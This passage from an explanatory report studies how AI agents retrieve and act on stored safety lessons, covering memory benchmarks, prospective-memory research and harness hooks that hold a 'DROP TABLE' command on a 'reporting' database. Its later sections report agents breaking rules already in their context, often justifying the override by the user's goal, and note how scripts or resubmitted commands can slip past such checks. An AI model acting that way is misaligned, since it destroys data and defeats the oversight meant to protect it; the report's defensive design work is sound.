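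| Method | Ordinary LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the whole conversation | 71.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o with the whole conversation | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o with the best of three embedding searches | 45.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o with SeCom | 57.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o with A-Mem | 59.6% | 17.2% |

The last three rows are memory systems that rewrite or reorganise what people said, and they did about as badly as plain embedding search. The first two rows involve no search, so a missed record can't explain those failures. The remark was already in the models' context, and they usually didn't use it.

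The scores are doubtful. Shi (2026), in *Madeleine*, ran the released code in October and got 44.8% for GPT-4o with the whole conversation, on a sample of 58 questions. GPT-4.1 mini scored 44.9% on all 401 questions. Higher scores have been reported for newer memory systems, such as 62.6% for *JustMem* (2026) and 74.8% for T-Mem, but under their own test conditions. T-Mem scored 51.9% when Shi ran its released code with the models listed in its paper.

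The filter also makes the benchmark deliberately hard, because it removed the pairs that similarity search would have handled. Developers therefore can't use the results to estimate how often search will miss a lesson for real requests. Shi had people rewrite 200 of the questions after reading the earlier remarks. Keyword search then put the right remark in its top ten 39% of the time, compared with 6% for the original questions. But these people may have borrowed words from the remarks they had just read, whereas a user thinking about a slow dashboard would not have just read the relevant remark.

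*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a second benchmark, which comes closer to safety lessons. In each of its 125 tasks, a fact about a user should change the answer to a seemingly unrelated request. For example, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, and macarons contain almond flour. Each fact went into a long history, followed by 38 more sessions. When asked directly, six memory systems recalled 76% to 100% of the facts. When the request was indirect, the right fact reached the model in at most 12% of cases, and no system answered more than 14.4% correctly. The same model answered 84% correctly when it was given the fact.

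Here most of the failures do come from the search. The researchers had again discarded the easy cases, 700 of their first 1,000 candidates, and one model both wrote and judged the answers. Neither problem could produce a 70-point gap between two conditions with the same tasks and judge. The billing rule is a slightly easier case than the allergy because the word "reporting" will eventually appear on the agent's screen.

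### A robot that searches with its next command

Similarity search does much better when the query resembles the stored record. *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences* (Zhao, Du and An, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a robot planning system with a memory of unsafe commands. Each record holds a command, the scene and the resulting harm. Before the robot acts, the system compares the planned command with these records and blocks it if there is a close match. The system also merges repeated cases into general rules, such as one against pushing fragile objects.

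| Method | Safe | Task completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety system | 52% | 98% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 78% | 89% | 11% |
| Memory of unsafe commands | 94% | 97% | 3% |

The test had 50 scenarios, so 94% means 47 safe outcomes, compared with 26 when there was no safety system. The memory started with ten violations. In the example on the researchers' slides, it held "push vase", with breakage as the harm, and the test command was "push glass vase", which adds one word. The two commands matched at 0.91, and after the block the planner went around the vase.

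The slides list generalising to new objects as a finding, but they don't separate commands that resembled the ten violations from those that didn't. A harder test would be the command "clear the shelf quickly" when there is a vase on the shelf. Zhao and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. Their results support searching with the planned command, but don't show how well the memory would work when an accident begins with a harmless-sounding command.

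### Four ways to improve the search

Shi provides the best comparison of remedies, testing many of them on LoCoMo-Plus with the same answering model and judge. Most return three turns of conversation, but T-Mem returns three longer scenes, and the version of QueryLink in this comparison returns more text.

| Method | Model calls to build the memory | Model calls per search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
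| Plain embedding search | 0 | 0 | 39.7% |
| HyDE: search with an imagined memory | 0 | 1 | 41.9% |
| QueryLink: rewrite records and query | 590 | 2 | 35.9% |
| T-Mem, with the same embedding model as the first row | 689 | 0 | 53.9% |
| Madeleine: embedding search trained on simulated lives | 0 | 0 | 52.4% |
| Madeleine, then a general reranker | 0 | 0 | 40.9% |
| Madeleine, then a reranker made for agent memory | 0 | 0 | 31.9% |

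**Searching with the planned action.** HyDE and QueryLink have a language model elaborate on what the user said, and neither beat plain search by a significant margin. When an agent is about to act, its planned action is a better query. Once the agent has written a command to delete a table in "reporting", the harness can search with that command, which takes one more embedding and no extra model call. If the billing rule then ranks first by keywords and second by embedding, its combined score is 0.0325, well above the cutoff.

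Apart from the robot memory, the evidence for this is indirect. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a household robot's next planned action and the state of the room against a set of rules. A dusty plate triggers a rule only when the robot is about to put food on it. The full system raised the rate of tasks completed safely by 30.3% with one model. It looks for exact matches rather than similar text, takes its rules from general norms rather than past corrections, and relies on another model to update the record of the room after every step.

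Searching by possible harm is less promising. In *Keep It InMind*, Li and colleagues consider a cat owner who asks about lilies, which are toxic to cats. They argue that the agent has to think of the cat first and search for "does the user keep a cat?", because no stored fact resembles "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?" One system they tested could plan and search for up to fifteen steps, but its accuracy was only 4.8% or 7.2%, depending on the embedding model. In the database case, "what could go wrong?" would match every warning in the store. An agent that always checks what depends on a system would instead ask "does anything live depend on reporting?", which uses the rule's own terms.

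An agent can also predict its upcoming steps and search with each one. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) does this in two rounds, using the facts found in the first to predict the steps in more detail in the second. The agent could then search with "open the reporting database" before it reaches that step, but this requires model calls on every request.

**Indexing by expected situations.** When T-Mem saves a memory, a language model writes descriptions of later situations in which each scene of the conversation might matter. The search then compares the query with these descriptions as well. In its developers' tests, removing the descriptions of future situations lowered the LoCoMo-Plus score from 74.8% to 62.3%, and also removing the descriptions of the scene itself lowered it to 52.6%. On ordinary LoCoMO, the same two changes lowered the score by less than half a point, so a team that tests only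 direct questions would see little benefit from the descriptions.

Shi's comparison supports the same conclusion, since T-Mem beat plain search by 14 points with the same embedding model. Some of that gain may come from returning scenes instead of single turns. Building the memory took Guo and colleagues about 969 model calls and 1.56 million tokens per conversation. A store of safety lessons would take far fewer of both, because only the lessons need this processing. The simplest version is in *Caching for the Future*, where the system prompts a model with "When useful?" for each new record and embeds the answer with the record. Processing 200 lessons this way would take 200 short calls. However, in a situation nobody anticipated, the system can still find the relevant lesson only by similarity.

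Madeleine does the imagining during training. For about three dollars, a language model wrote about 96,000 pairs of earlier facts and later remarks from simulated lives. Shi used these pairs to train the part of the embedding model that encodes queries. Encoding a query then takes 71 milliseconds instead of 38. On InMind's indirect requests, the trained model found the right fact in its top ten results 27.7% of the time, up from 5.6%. That is a large improvement on a very low figure, and the simulated lives contain diets and swimming lessons, so there is little reason to expect the same gain for facts about databases.

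**Reserving places for safety lessons.** The harness can run a second search over the lessons alone and always return the two or three best matches. The billing rule is then ranked only against other lessons, not against notes about dashboards. The extra search takes little compute and adds perhaps 150 tokens, but it will often bring in lessons that don't apply. Cue overload also recurs once the store has many lessons about databases.

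None of these studies tests reserved places directly. T-Mem comes closest, because it adds a summary of each speaker outside the limit on search results. Removing that summary lowered scores by 1.5 points on LoCoMo and 1.0 on LoCoMo-Plus. A reserved place helps only if it holds the right lesson. MemoryOS, one of the six systems in InMind, added a user profile to every context, yet the right fact reached the model in at most 7.2% of indirect cases.

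A milder option is to multiply a lesson's score. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) keeps a list of commitments, each tied to a date or a trigger. When a commitment comes due, the similarity scores of the records linked to it are raised. No model runs during the search. In the first table, multiplying the billing rule's cosine by 1.5 would give 0.615 and move it into third place in the embedding ranking. If its cosine had been 0.1, it would have needed a multiplier of almost 6 to get there, and a multiplier that large would put lessons at the top of nearly every search.

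**Reranking by a model.** A reranker is a model that reads the query alongside each of the top 50 or so records and reorders them. In Shi's tests, reranking reduced the share of questions for which the right remark came first from 62% to 35% with the general reranker, and to 18% with the one made for agent memory. This is probably because these models judge whether a text matches the query, and LoCoMo-Plus is designed so that the right remark doesn't. A reranker that Shi trained on the simulated lives improved on plain search, but less than training the query side did, and it took 20 extra passes through the model for each search.

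A large language model might do better if the harness asked it whether any of the retrieved rules would change what the agent should do next, rather than whether a record matches the request. The 84% score in InMind suggests that a model can often see the connection when it has both texts. But it can't use a lesson that ranked 51st if it receives only the top 50. A store of 200 lessons of 50 tokens each is only 10,000 tokens, so a separate model could read all of it before any command that deletes data. In InMind, a model that read a plain file of up to 200 lines in full answered 68.8% of questions correctly, against 16% with the best search. The file had to be rewritten after every session, and it could not hold thousands of lessons. When the store is small and destructive commands are rare, reading everything costs a few cents and lets the model see the billing rule even if it doesn't resemble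 a request about a dashboard.

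## Bringing up a lesson at the moment of action

An agent can find the billing rule only if something prompts it to search. The user who wants a faster dashboard doesn't ask whether the agent has any rules about "reporting", and an agent that is deleting tables has no obvious reason to check. This makes most safety lessons a prospective memory problem, in which the agent has to remember the rule at the right moment without being asked.

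*Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone who has a message for a friend, meets her, and has to remember the message while they are talking about something else.

### How people remember without being asked

Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel distinguished two kinds of prospective memory task in 1990. In an event-based task, a person has to act when something happens, such as buying bread when they pass a shop. In a time-based task, they have to act at a certain time, such as taking medicine at nine. According to *Looking for cues over time*, time-based tasks demand more initiative because people have to keep checking the clock. The billing rule is event-based because it applies whenever the agent is about to change "reporting". A ban on changes during the nightly billing run would be time-based.

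In 2000 McDaniel and Einstein proposed the multiprocess framework, in which people carry out event-based tasks in two ways. They can monitor, keeping the intention in mind and watching for the cue, or they can rely on spontaneous retrieval, in which the cue brings the intention to mind.

Watching for a cue takes effort. Rebekah Smith gave people six words to watch for while they judged whether strings of letters were real words. Watching for the words slowed their judgements, and the people who slowed down most remembered best.

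Spontaneous retrieval takes much less effort but depends on the cue. Suppose that people doing this word task must press a key when they see "rake". McDaniel and colleagues call this a focal cue because the task already requires people to read the word. If they must press the key for any word that begins with "r", the cue is non-focal, because the task doesn't require attention to first letters. In one experiment the cue appeared only once, after more than 500 trials, when few people were still monitoring. People usually responded to a focal cue and rarely to a non-focal one. McDaniel and colleagues attribute this to encoding specificity, since people process a focal cue in the same way as when they formed the intention.

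In another experiment, researchers told people to ignore the extra task for now, then interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about. None of the 82 people mentioned the task before its cue first appeared, but about 40% did just after seeing it. Spontaneous retrieval can still fail under pressure. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes an experiment in which generating random numbers disrupted such retrieval, although a moderately demanding second task had not.

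An agent can also monitor, by having the model compare every command with the rules in its context, but this competes with the rest of its work. The closest equivalent to spontaneous retrieval is a trigger in the harness that brings up a lesson when a certain event occurs, so the model doesn't have to monitor. The human experiments suggest choosing a trigger that the agent has to deal with anyway. The agent must connect to the "reporting" database to delete a table, so the name is a focal cue. The database also feeds live billing, which matters more, but the agent can delete a table without thinking about that.

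### Planning the cue in advance

People can strengthen the link between a cue and an action by making a plan in the form "if X happens, then I will do Y", which psychologists call an implementation intention. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests and found that such plans improved outcomes by 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the type of outcome. The effect was larger when plans used the if-then format, when people were highly motivated, and when people rehearsed their plans. Another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (2026), found an effect of 0.31 across 42 studies.

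*The effect of implementation intention on prospective memory* (2015) found that making a plan improved prospective memory by 0.45 standard deviations in young adults and 0.68 in older adults. An effect of 0.45 means that the average person with a plan does better than about two thirds of people without one. In the experiment reported in *Effect of Encoding on Prospective Memory*, people also responded correctly more often when they had learned a specific cue (82% of the time) than when they had learned a general one (75%).

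People can also keep acting on an if-then plan after it is no longer needed. In *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors*, Guo, Gan and colleagues (2023) had 58 students press the space bar whenever certain letters appeared, then told them this part was over. When the main task was easy, students who had made an if-then plan pressed the bar by mistake more often than those who had not. When the main task was harder, there was no difference.

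These effects are too modest to predict how well a software trigger will work. A plan makes a person more likely to notice the cue, whereas a harness can check for it before every command. The research is more useful as a guide to writing the condition, which should be specific and end when the rule ends.

### Knowing a fact without acting on it

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models bring up an earlier remark when it becomes relevant. In one scenario, a user mentions that a cello is in the taxi's trunk. After discussing other things, the user writes that they have arrived. The model should then remind them about the cello without being asked.

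The benchmark, published in June, has 1,265 tasks based on 488 scenarios. The scenarios cover changes in a situation, deadlines, personal rules, interrupted work and unsafe shortcuts in code. Zhang and colleagues wrote 82 of the original scenarios and used a language model to produce more. They checked that GPT-4.1 could solve each scenario when it saw only the remark and the later trigger. They also removed any scenario in which GPT-4.1 could guess the right reminder from the trigger alone in five attempts.

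For 440 of the scenarios, GPT-4o was also tested with a matching factual question, such as where the cello was, at the end of the same dialogue. It answered at least 98% of these questions correctly in dialogues of up to 100,000 tokens. Without the question, it gave the reminder in over 90% of cases when the dialogue held only the remark and the trigger. That rate had already fallen to 63% in ordinary dialogues of about 2,500 tokens, which was much of the total drop, and it was under 40% at 100,000 tokens.

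This is the clearest evidence that recall tests overstate how well a lesson will work. The gap was much smaller when the trigger repeated words from the earlier remark. Scenarios about personal rules usually had this overlap, and GPT-4o still acted on about 90% of them at 100,000 tokens.

The table shows results for three kinds of task. In the second kind, the user added another request to the trigger, such as one for a Thai restaurant. In the third, the risk had gone away, perhaps because the taxi driver had already mentioned the cello, so the model should not have brought it up.

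| Model and memory | Reminded the user | Reminded despite another request | Stayed silent when no longer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole dialogue | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, whole dialogue | 73% | 37% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning, whole dialogue | 90% | 65% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, whole dialogue | 98% | 92% | 44% |
| The same, 40,000 tokens | 93% | 78% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1, embedding search | 69% | 28% | 63% |
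| GPT-4.1, A-Mem | 51% | 23% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1, Mem0 | 71% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1, simplified Letta | 75% | 54% | 55% |

An extra request made every system in the table less likely to give the reminder. A request like "Clear out old tables so the dashboard loads faster, and send me last month's traffic figures" may therefore be more dangerous than its first half alone, even though the second half is harmless.

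The wording of the original remark also mattered. The researchers added an explicit request to some remarks, such as asking for a heads-up if the user seemed to have forgotten, without mentioning the situation in which the reminder would be needed. With the request, GPT-4.1 gave all of the reminders on tasks about a changed situation, up from 57%. In dialogues of 40,000 tokens, its rate rose from 32% to 81%, but it reached only 41% when another request came with the trigger. This is another reason for the billing record to state the duty to ask.

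### Always-visible memory and its limits

The simplified Letta system performed best of the four memory systems because it copied Letta's earlier split between core memory and a searchable archive. After each turn, a language model decided whether to add anything to core memory, which held up to 2,000 characters.

Core memory worked very well for deadlines. In one dialogue, the user mentioned an anniversary toast at 4:45 PM, then discussed photography and asked what time it was while organising camera files. The embedding searches returned notes about photography, but core memory already contained the toast, so the question didn't have to relate to it. Across all the deadline tasks without an extra request, the relevant fact was in core memory 93% of the time and in the archive results 4% of the time.

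For unsafe shortcuts in code, however, core memory held only 17% of the facts, while the archive search returned 94%. Facts such as the cello's location reached core memory 33% of the time. The model that chose what to keep evidently treated appointments as important and left out many facts whose danger would appear only later. The billing rule is more like a shortcut in code than an appointment, so such a model might leave it out too. A team that relies on a model to pin lessons should check whether it pins the ones about dangers.

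Core memory also did not prevent unnecessary reminders. When no reminder was needed, GPT-4.1 still gave one in 45% of cases with the Letta system, compared with 23% when it had the whole dialogue.

### The cost of reminding too often

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning gave nearly every useful reminder, but it also gave 56% of the unnecessary ones. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct this with instructions on a sample of 260 tasks. When they told GPT-5.2 that they would penalise false alarms heavily, its score for staying silent rose by 13 percentage points, but its score for reminders that came with another request fell by 35. When they told GPT-4o to remind the user at the slightest hint of relevance, its score rose by 28 points for simple reminders and by 46 for those with another request, but its score for staying silent fell by 35.

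Instructions like these mostly trade one kind of error for another. For the billing rule, a team should usually accept more false alarms, because an unnecessary question takes only a minute. Doing the same for every stored preference would make the agent tiresome to use.

Models also gave fewer unprompted reminders after difficult work. The researchers had a reasoning version of Qwen3 solve a competition maths problem between the remark and the trigger. It gave about 76% of the reminders after attempts of about 3,000 tokens and 40% after attempts of about 50,000. After attempts of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave 47% of the reminders when it had solved the problem and 38% when it had not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt leaves the model less spare capacity, although it may also leave more confusing text in the context. In either case, an agent that has struggled with a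 bug for an hour can't be relied on to remember the billing rule without a cue.

TriggerBench mostly tests conversation, where the right action is to say something, so it can't show how often an agent would run a harmful command. GPT-4o judged the responses and agreed with two of the researchers on 93–94% of a sample of 104. The age of the tested models is a greater limitation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 from 2025, so the exact scores are weak evidence about the best models of December 2026.

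### A simulated week with newer models

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and six other models. Each agent went through a simulated week of 80 steps. At every step it chose an everyday activity and decided which of its postponed tasks, if any, to carry out. Some of the 81 postponed tasks were due at a certain time and others after an event. Fifteen depended on information that the agent would see only if it checked a particular source, such as a booking portal.

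The score, called F1, penalises both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × correct actions / (2 × correct actions + false alarms + missed actions)

Liu and Gabriel tried eight setups with each model. The best setup, which let the agent choose whether to receive regular reminders to check for new information, averaged 65.1% across the models. GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% with it, the highest score of any run. Newer models do better, but they still make many errors.

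When the software sent a reminder every 30 simulated minutes, false alarms rose from 199 to 489 across the eight models, and the average score fell from 60.0% to 57.8%. These reminders only suggested that the agent check its sources. They did not repeat any particular task, so the result doesn't count against Gamage's recommendation to restate a specific prohibition at intervals.

Agents did worst when they had to look for the cue. No setup completed more than 16.7% of the tasks that required checking a source other than the clock. No setup got beyond 50% on tasks carried over from an earlier day or on tasks that the user had changed. A safety lesson usually comes from an earlier day, and the agent may also have to look for its cue. For example, a script called "cleanup.py" might connect to the reporting database, but the agent would learn this only by opening it.

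### Who starts the retrieval

Developers can leave retrieval to the model or build it into the harness. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for evaluating memory systems, treats these as separate strategies. If the harness searches before each of the user's turns, a search always happens, but it comes too early for the billing rule because the agent may then run 30 commands before the user writes again.

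*Delivery, Not Storage* compared the two approaches on a real coding task. Claude Sonnet 5 had to add a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source program. Before each run, the experimenter put four useful notes in the memory store. One was a warning about a particular file, with a trigger that fired when the agent first used it.

| Who started retrieval | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1 | No memory calls in 114 turns |
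| The harness, by adding notes to requests sent to the model | 1 | Notes arrived in 5 requests |
| The harness, at fixed points in the session | 2 | Notes arrived at the start; the warning arrived when the agent first used the file |

In the first run, the agent had working memory tools and instructions to use them but never opened the memory store. In the two runs in the last row, the warning arrived after about 20 seconds in one and about seven minutes in the other. The harness checked its triggers 75 times in those runs and produced no false alarms. After receiving notes, some agents began to use the memory tools themselves, for instance by replacing a warning that their changes had made obsolete.

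This is very little evidence, since it comes from four runs of one task with one model. Swapnanil Saha, the paper's only author, also built the memory tool. The store held so few notes that a false alarm was unlikely. All four agents, including the one that never read its notes, finished the feature and passed the tests. The experiment therefore shows that the harness delivered the notes more reliably, but not that the notes prevented a mistake. Two of the paper's five kinds of trigger, those based on time and those based on named parts of the code, never fired.

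Two of the harness's limits would matter for a safety lesson. It limited how much it added at the start of a session, which excluded one of the four notes, and it showed the file warning only once until the next compaction. If it also showed the billing rule only once, the agent might see the rule when it first read from "reporting" and not see it again hours later, just before deleting a table.

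A second model can also decide when a lesson is relevant. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory agent that follows the main agent's work and decides at intervals whether to send a reminder or stay silent. Adding it raised the main agent's success rate by 8.3 percentage points on a benchmark of command-line tasks and by 6.8 on one of customer-service tasks. This is what psychologists call monitoring, except that a separate model does it. The memory agent can recognise situations that nobody wrote a trigger for, but it costs more to run than a fixed check and can miss things that a fixed check would catch.

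### Keeping an intention until it is due

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Pro-Memory, a November 2026 system that treats remembering an intention and deciding to act on it as separate tasks. An agent can find a relevant note before it should act on it. For example, if a user wants slides shared after the boss approves them, a message about revising the slides is relevant but is not a reason to share them.

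Pro-Memory works in four phases.

1. **Formation.** A language model looks for future goals in each new message or event. It records the goal, any condition for acting, whether the goal applies once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it.
2. **Maintenance.** The system keeps the goal on a list of pending intentions, whether or not anyone mentions it again. If the user changes the timing, the system links the new message to the goal and keeps the original too.
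3. **Initiation.** At each step, the model selects up to eight pending intentions and rereads the messages linked to them. For each one it decides to act, to look up a missing fact or to wait. It can also mark the intention as fulfilled or cancelled.
4. **Enactment.** The system combines these decisions with what the agent was already planning to do and checks the result. It then removes any one-time intention that it has acted on.

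*Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) uses a simpler record, containing only a trigger, an action and a status, for small models. Fixed rules handle each change of status, and the model interprets the text.

Bei and colleagues tested Pro-Memory on PM-Bench with several models. The table gives F1 scores for three of them.

| Model | No memory | Wu and colleagues' memory agent | Pro-Memory |
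|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 73% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 65% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 69% | 70% |

T-Mem, which did well in searches for remarks that don't resemble the question, scored only 52–63% here. In one case the user wanted the agent to call an insurance desk at a certain time and later cancelled the call. T-Mem retrieved the request whenever something related came up and proposed calling too early. Pro-Memory waited, detected the cancellation and did not propose the call again.

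Some of Pro-Memory's lead may come from extra feedback. With the two Claude models, it received the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day and used it to improve later decisions. It received no such feedback with GPT-4o on this benchmark, where it led Wu and colleagues' system by only one point. Agents in real use rarely have an evaluator to tell them which reminders they missed.

Tests with parts of the system removed also complicate the explanation, because the links to the original messages may matter more than the list of pending intentions, at least over one simulated week. Discarding every pending intention when a new event arrived lowered the score by only about two points, probably because the agent could still see earlier requests in its own context. Removing the links lowered Haiku's score by more than eight points and more than doubled its false alarms.

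Pro-Memory still missed between 25% and 37% of the scheduled tasks, too many for a rule that protects a company's invoices. It also depends on a model to decide whether a goal applies once or repeatedly. If the model labelled the billing rule as a one-time intention, the system would remove it after the agent first asked the user. A safety lesson should stay active until an authorized person withdraws it.

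### Writing a trigger

For a lesson with an identifiable moment of danger, the most reliable approach is for the harness to check a written condition just before the agent acts. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) describes this design. When the system saves a lesson such as "run unit tests before deploying this project", a language model writes a short program that recognises deployment commands for that project. The harness runs the program before each tool call and can use the type of event, the visible state of the task, and the agent's proposed action.

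Many harnesses can already run the check as a hook, which is code that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) describes one kind of hook that runs immediately before a tool call, while the agent waits, and can block the call. Another kind runs immediately after the call, so it can check the format of a file but can't prevent the call from deleting a table.

A developer can write a trigger in five steps.

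1. **Find the last safe moment.** For the billing rule, this is after the agent has written a command that changes "reporting" and before the harness runs it.
2. **Find a cue that will be there whatever the user asked for.** For the billing rule, this is the database's name. Decision Context finds a similar moment automatically by linking each correction to the step before the mistake.
3. **Turn the cue into a condition that software can check.** A language model can draft the condition, but a person should read it if the harm would be serious.
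4. **Hold the action while the model reads the lesson.** If the harness adds the rule to the context but lets the command run, the model will read the rule after the tables have gone.
5. **Decide when the trigger repeats and when it ends.** The billing trigger should fire for each new change to the database. A lesson about a one-off migration can end when the migration does.

The condition can use several kinds of cue, and each has its own weakness.

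| Cue | Example for the reporting database | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Path | The agent opens the file that holds the database's settings | A database command may not open any file |
| Tool | The agent uses its database tool | The same tool also serves databases with no special rule |
| Command | The command names "reporting" and would change it | A script can hide both facts |
| Event | A session starts, compaction ends or the agent begins restoring a backup | The change may come hours later |
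| Time | The nightly billing run is in progress | A slow command can start before the run and continue into it |

Developers can combine cues. Requiring both a tool and a database name will produce fewer false alarms than accepting either, but it will miss more relevant actions. Time conditions need an estimate of how long the command will take. If the billing run starts at 1:00, a check of only the current time would wrongly allow a 20-minute command at 12:50.

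### A trigger for the reporting database

For the billing rule, the condition could be a simple text match:

```
Check:    before every shell or database command
Fire if:  the command contains "reporting" and any of
          ALTER, CREATE, DELETE, DROP, INSERT, TRUNCATE, UPDATE
Then:     hold the command and show the model:
          "Before changing anything in the database 'reporting',
          ask the user and wait for an answer."
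Repeat:   for every new command that matches
End:      when the user withdraws the rule
```

Suppose the agent decides to delete a table called "invoices_2023" and writes:

`psql -d reporting -c "DROP TABLE invoices_2023"`

The command contains "reporting" and "DROP", so the harness holds it and shows the model the rule. The model can then ask the user before the command runs. This works even though the original request was about a slow dashboard, because the trigger doesn't depend on the request.

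**A case it misses.** The agent finds a script that a colleague wrote last year and runs it:

`python cleanup.py --older-than 90d`

The script reads the database's name from a settings file and deletes every table older than 90 days. The command contains neither "reporting" nor any of the listed words, so the trigger doesn't fire. Adding "cleanup.py" to the condition would help only with that script. A better check would run between the agent's computer and its databases, where software can detect which database a connection reaches and what each statement would do, even when a script sends it. If the team can't build this, the harness could show the rule before running any script that has access to the database's password. That would catch "cleanup.py" but cause many more false alarms. The pinned copy of the rule also gives some protection, but only if the model infers that the script might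 affect "reporting".

**A case where it fires needlessly.** While looking for the cause of an error, the agent searches a folder of code that is also called "reporting":

`grep -rn "DROP TABLE" reporting/`

This command only lists lines of text that contain "DROP TABLE" and does not connect to a database. But it contains both words, so the harness holds it and shows the rule. The model should recognise that the rule doesn't apply and submit the command again. To avoid a loop, the harness should let an identical command through the second time, unless it also enforces the rule by requiring the user's approval.

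Ignoring every command that starts with "grep" would create a new gap, because a longer command can start with a harmless search and pass the results to a program that deletes the matching tables. For a rule with this much at stake, it is better to accept the needless firing, which adds one model call and a few dozen tokens. Needless firings are a bigger problem if each one also interrupts the user. Suppose the agent runs 1,000 commands a week, of which two would change "reporting", and the trigger also fires on 1% of the others. The user would see about ten needless questions for every two that mattered, and might soon start approving them without reading. The harness can therefore show the rule to the model on a loose match like this one, and interrupt the user only when the model flags the command or a stricter check confirms that it would change the database.

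## Getting the agent to follow a lesson it has retrieved

Suppose the billing trigger works. The agent writes a command to delete "invoices_2023", the harness holds it, and the model reads that it must ask the user before changing anything in "reporting". The lesson has arrived in time, but the model can still resubmit the command, and a harness that lets an identical command through the second time will run it.

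Theories of retrieval don't explain why an agent fails to follow a rule it has retrieved. The agent must still put the rule ahead of the task, and a better cue won't make it do that.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule they have just read. It gave 12 open-weight models office tasks in simulated organisations, such as processing payments when one lacked an approval. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could finish only by breaking a rule. The user was away, so the agent should have stopped and reported back. Agents broke rules stated in internal documents in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% when there was also pressure from the harness to keep going until the work was done.

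In 98.3% of the violations under that pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before it first used a work tool. According to a language model's review of 98 of these violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it in 87. The agent usually justified overriding a rule by citing the user's goal. Violation rates ranged from 1.0% of runs for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

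When the user stated the same rule in the request, agents under the same pressure broke it in only 8.5% of runs. Agents might therefore follow the billing rule more often if the harness presented it as the user's own instruction instead of as a passage from a file. But part of the difference could be because the request also named the items that the rule covered, while agents with the document had to work these out from their tools.

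### The gap between access and compliance

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *TellOnce*, using real corrections from one user. From two months of that person's work with coding agents, they collected 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned 19 of these into test tasks and removed the correction from each prompt. The tasks contained 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its debugging files. The other 123 cases supplied the content of the memory stores. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

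| What the agent received | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with scope and criteria, checked during execution | 70.1% |

The top row shows how often agents did the right thing without the lesson. Putting every rule in the agents' context raised compliance by only 23.4 of a possible 68.4 points. Better search could not have prevented the remaining violations, because the agents already had all the rules.

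Mem0 scored 12.5 points lower than the full list, but search may not account for the whole gap. Mem0's records described the user's preferences, while the list was written as directives, and Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that agents follow directives more consistently than descriptions of past corrections. Cutting the list down to the relevant rules made almost no difference, so the irrelevant ones probably weren't distracting the models, though a list of hundreds of rules might distract them.

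The last condition used the same preferences as the one above it, but it gave each rule an explicit scope and a criterion for success, and checked the agent's behaviour against that criterion. No condition added the scope and criterion without the checking, so it's unclear how much each change contributed to the 16-point gain. The rules also concerned one person's habits of cleaning up, working and writing, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents would obey a rule about billing.

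### Turning a correction into a check

TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built in response, works in five steps.

1. Extract the correction. A language model looks for one in each user message and must support any new rule with the user's exact words.
2. Set its scope. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" ends with the task, whereas a similar instruction about the whole project becomes a lasting rule.
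3. Compile it. The system writes a programmatic check for a simple rule that applies everywhere, and criteria for a language model if the rule needs interpretation. A clear rule that neither can check stays as guidance, and an ambiguous one stays inactive.
4. Validate the check. The compiler invents three to nine cases, and a separate reviewer labels them without seeing the expected answers. The check goes into use only if the labels agree and it judges every case correctly.
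5. Check the agent's work before an action, after it produces a file, or before it delivers a reply. The system can refuse an action in advance, but it can't undo one.

Zhou and colleagues let the system learn from simulated users, then froze its rules and tested it on new tasks. The ClawArena tasks involve multi-step work with files, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning travel. The table shows the share of responses that broke at least one applicable preference.

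| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | Selected rules as text | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
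| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

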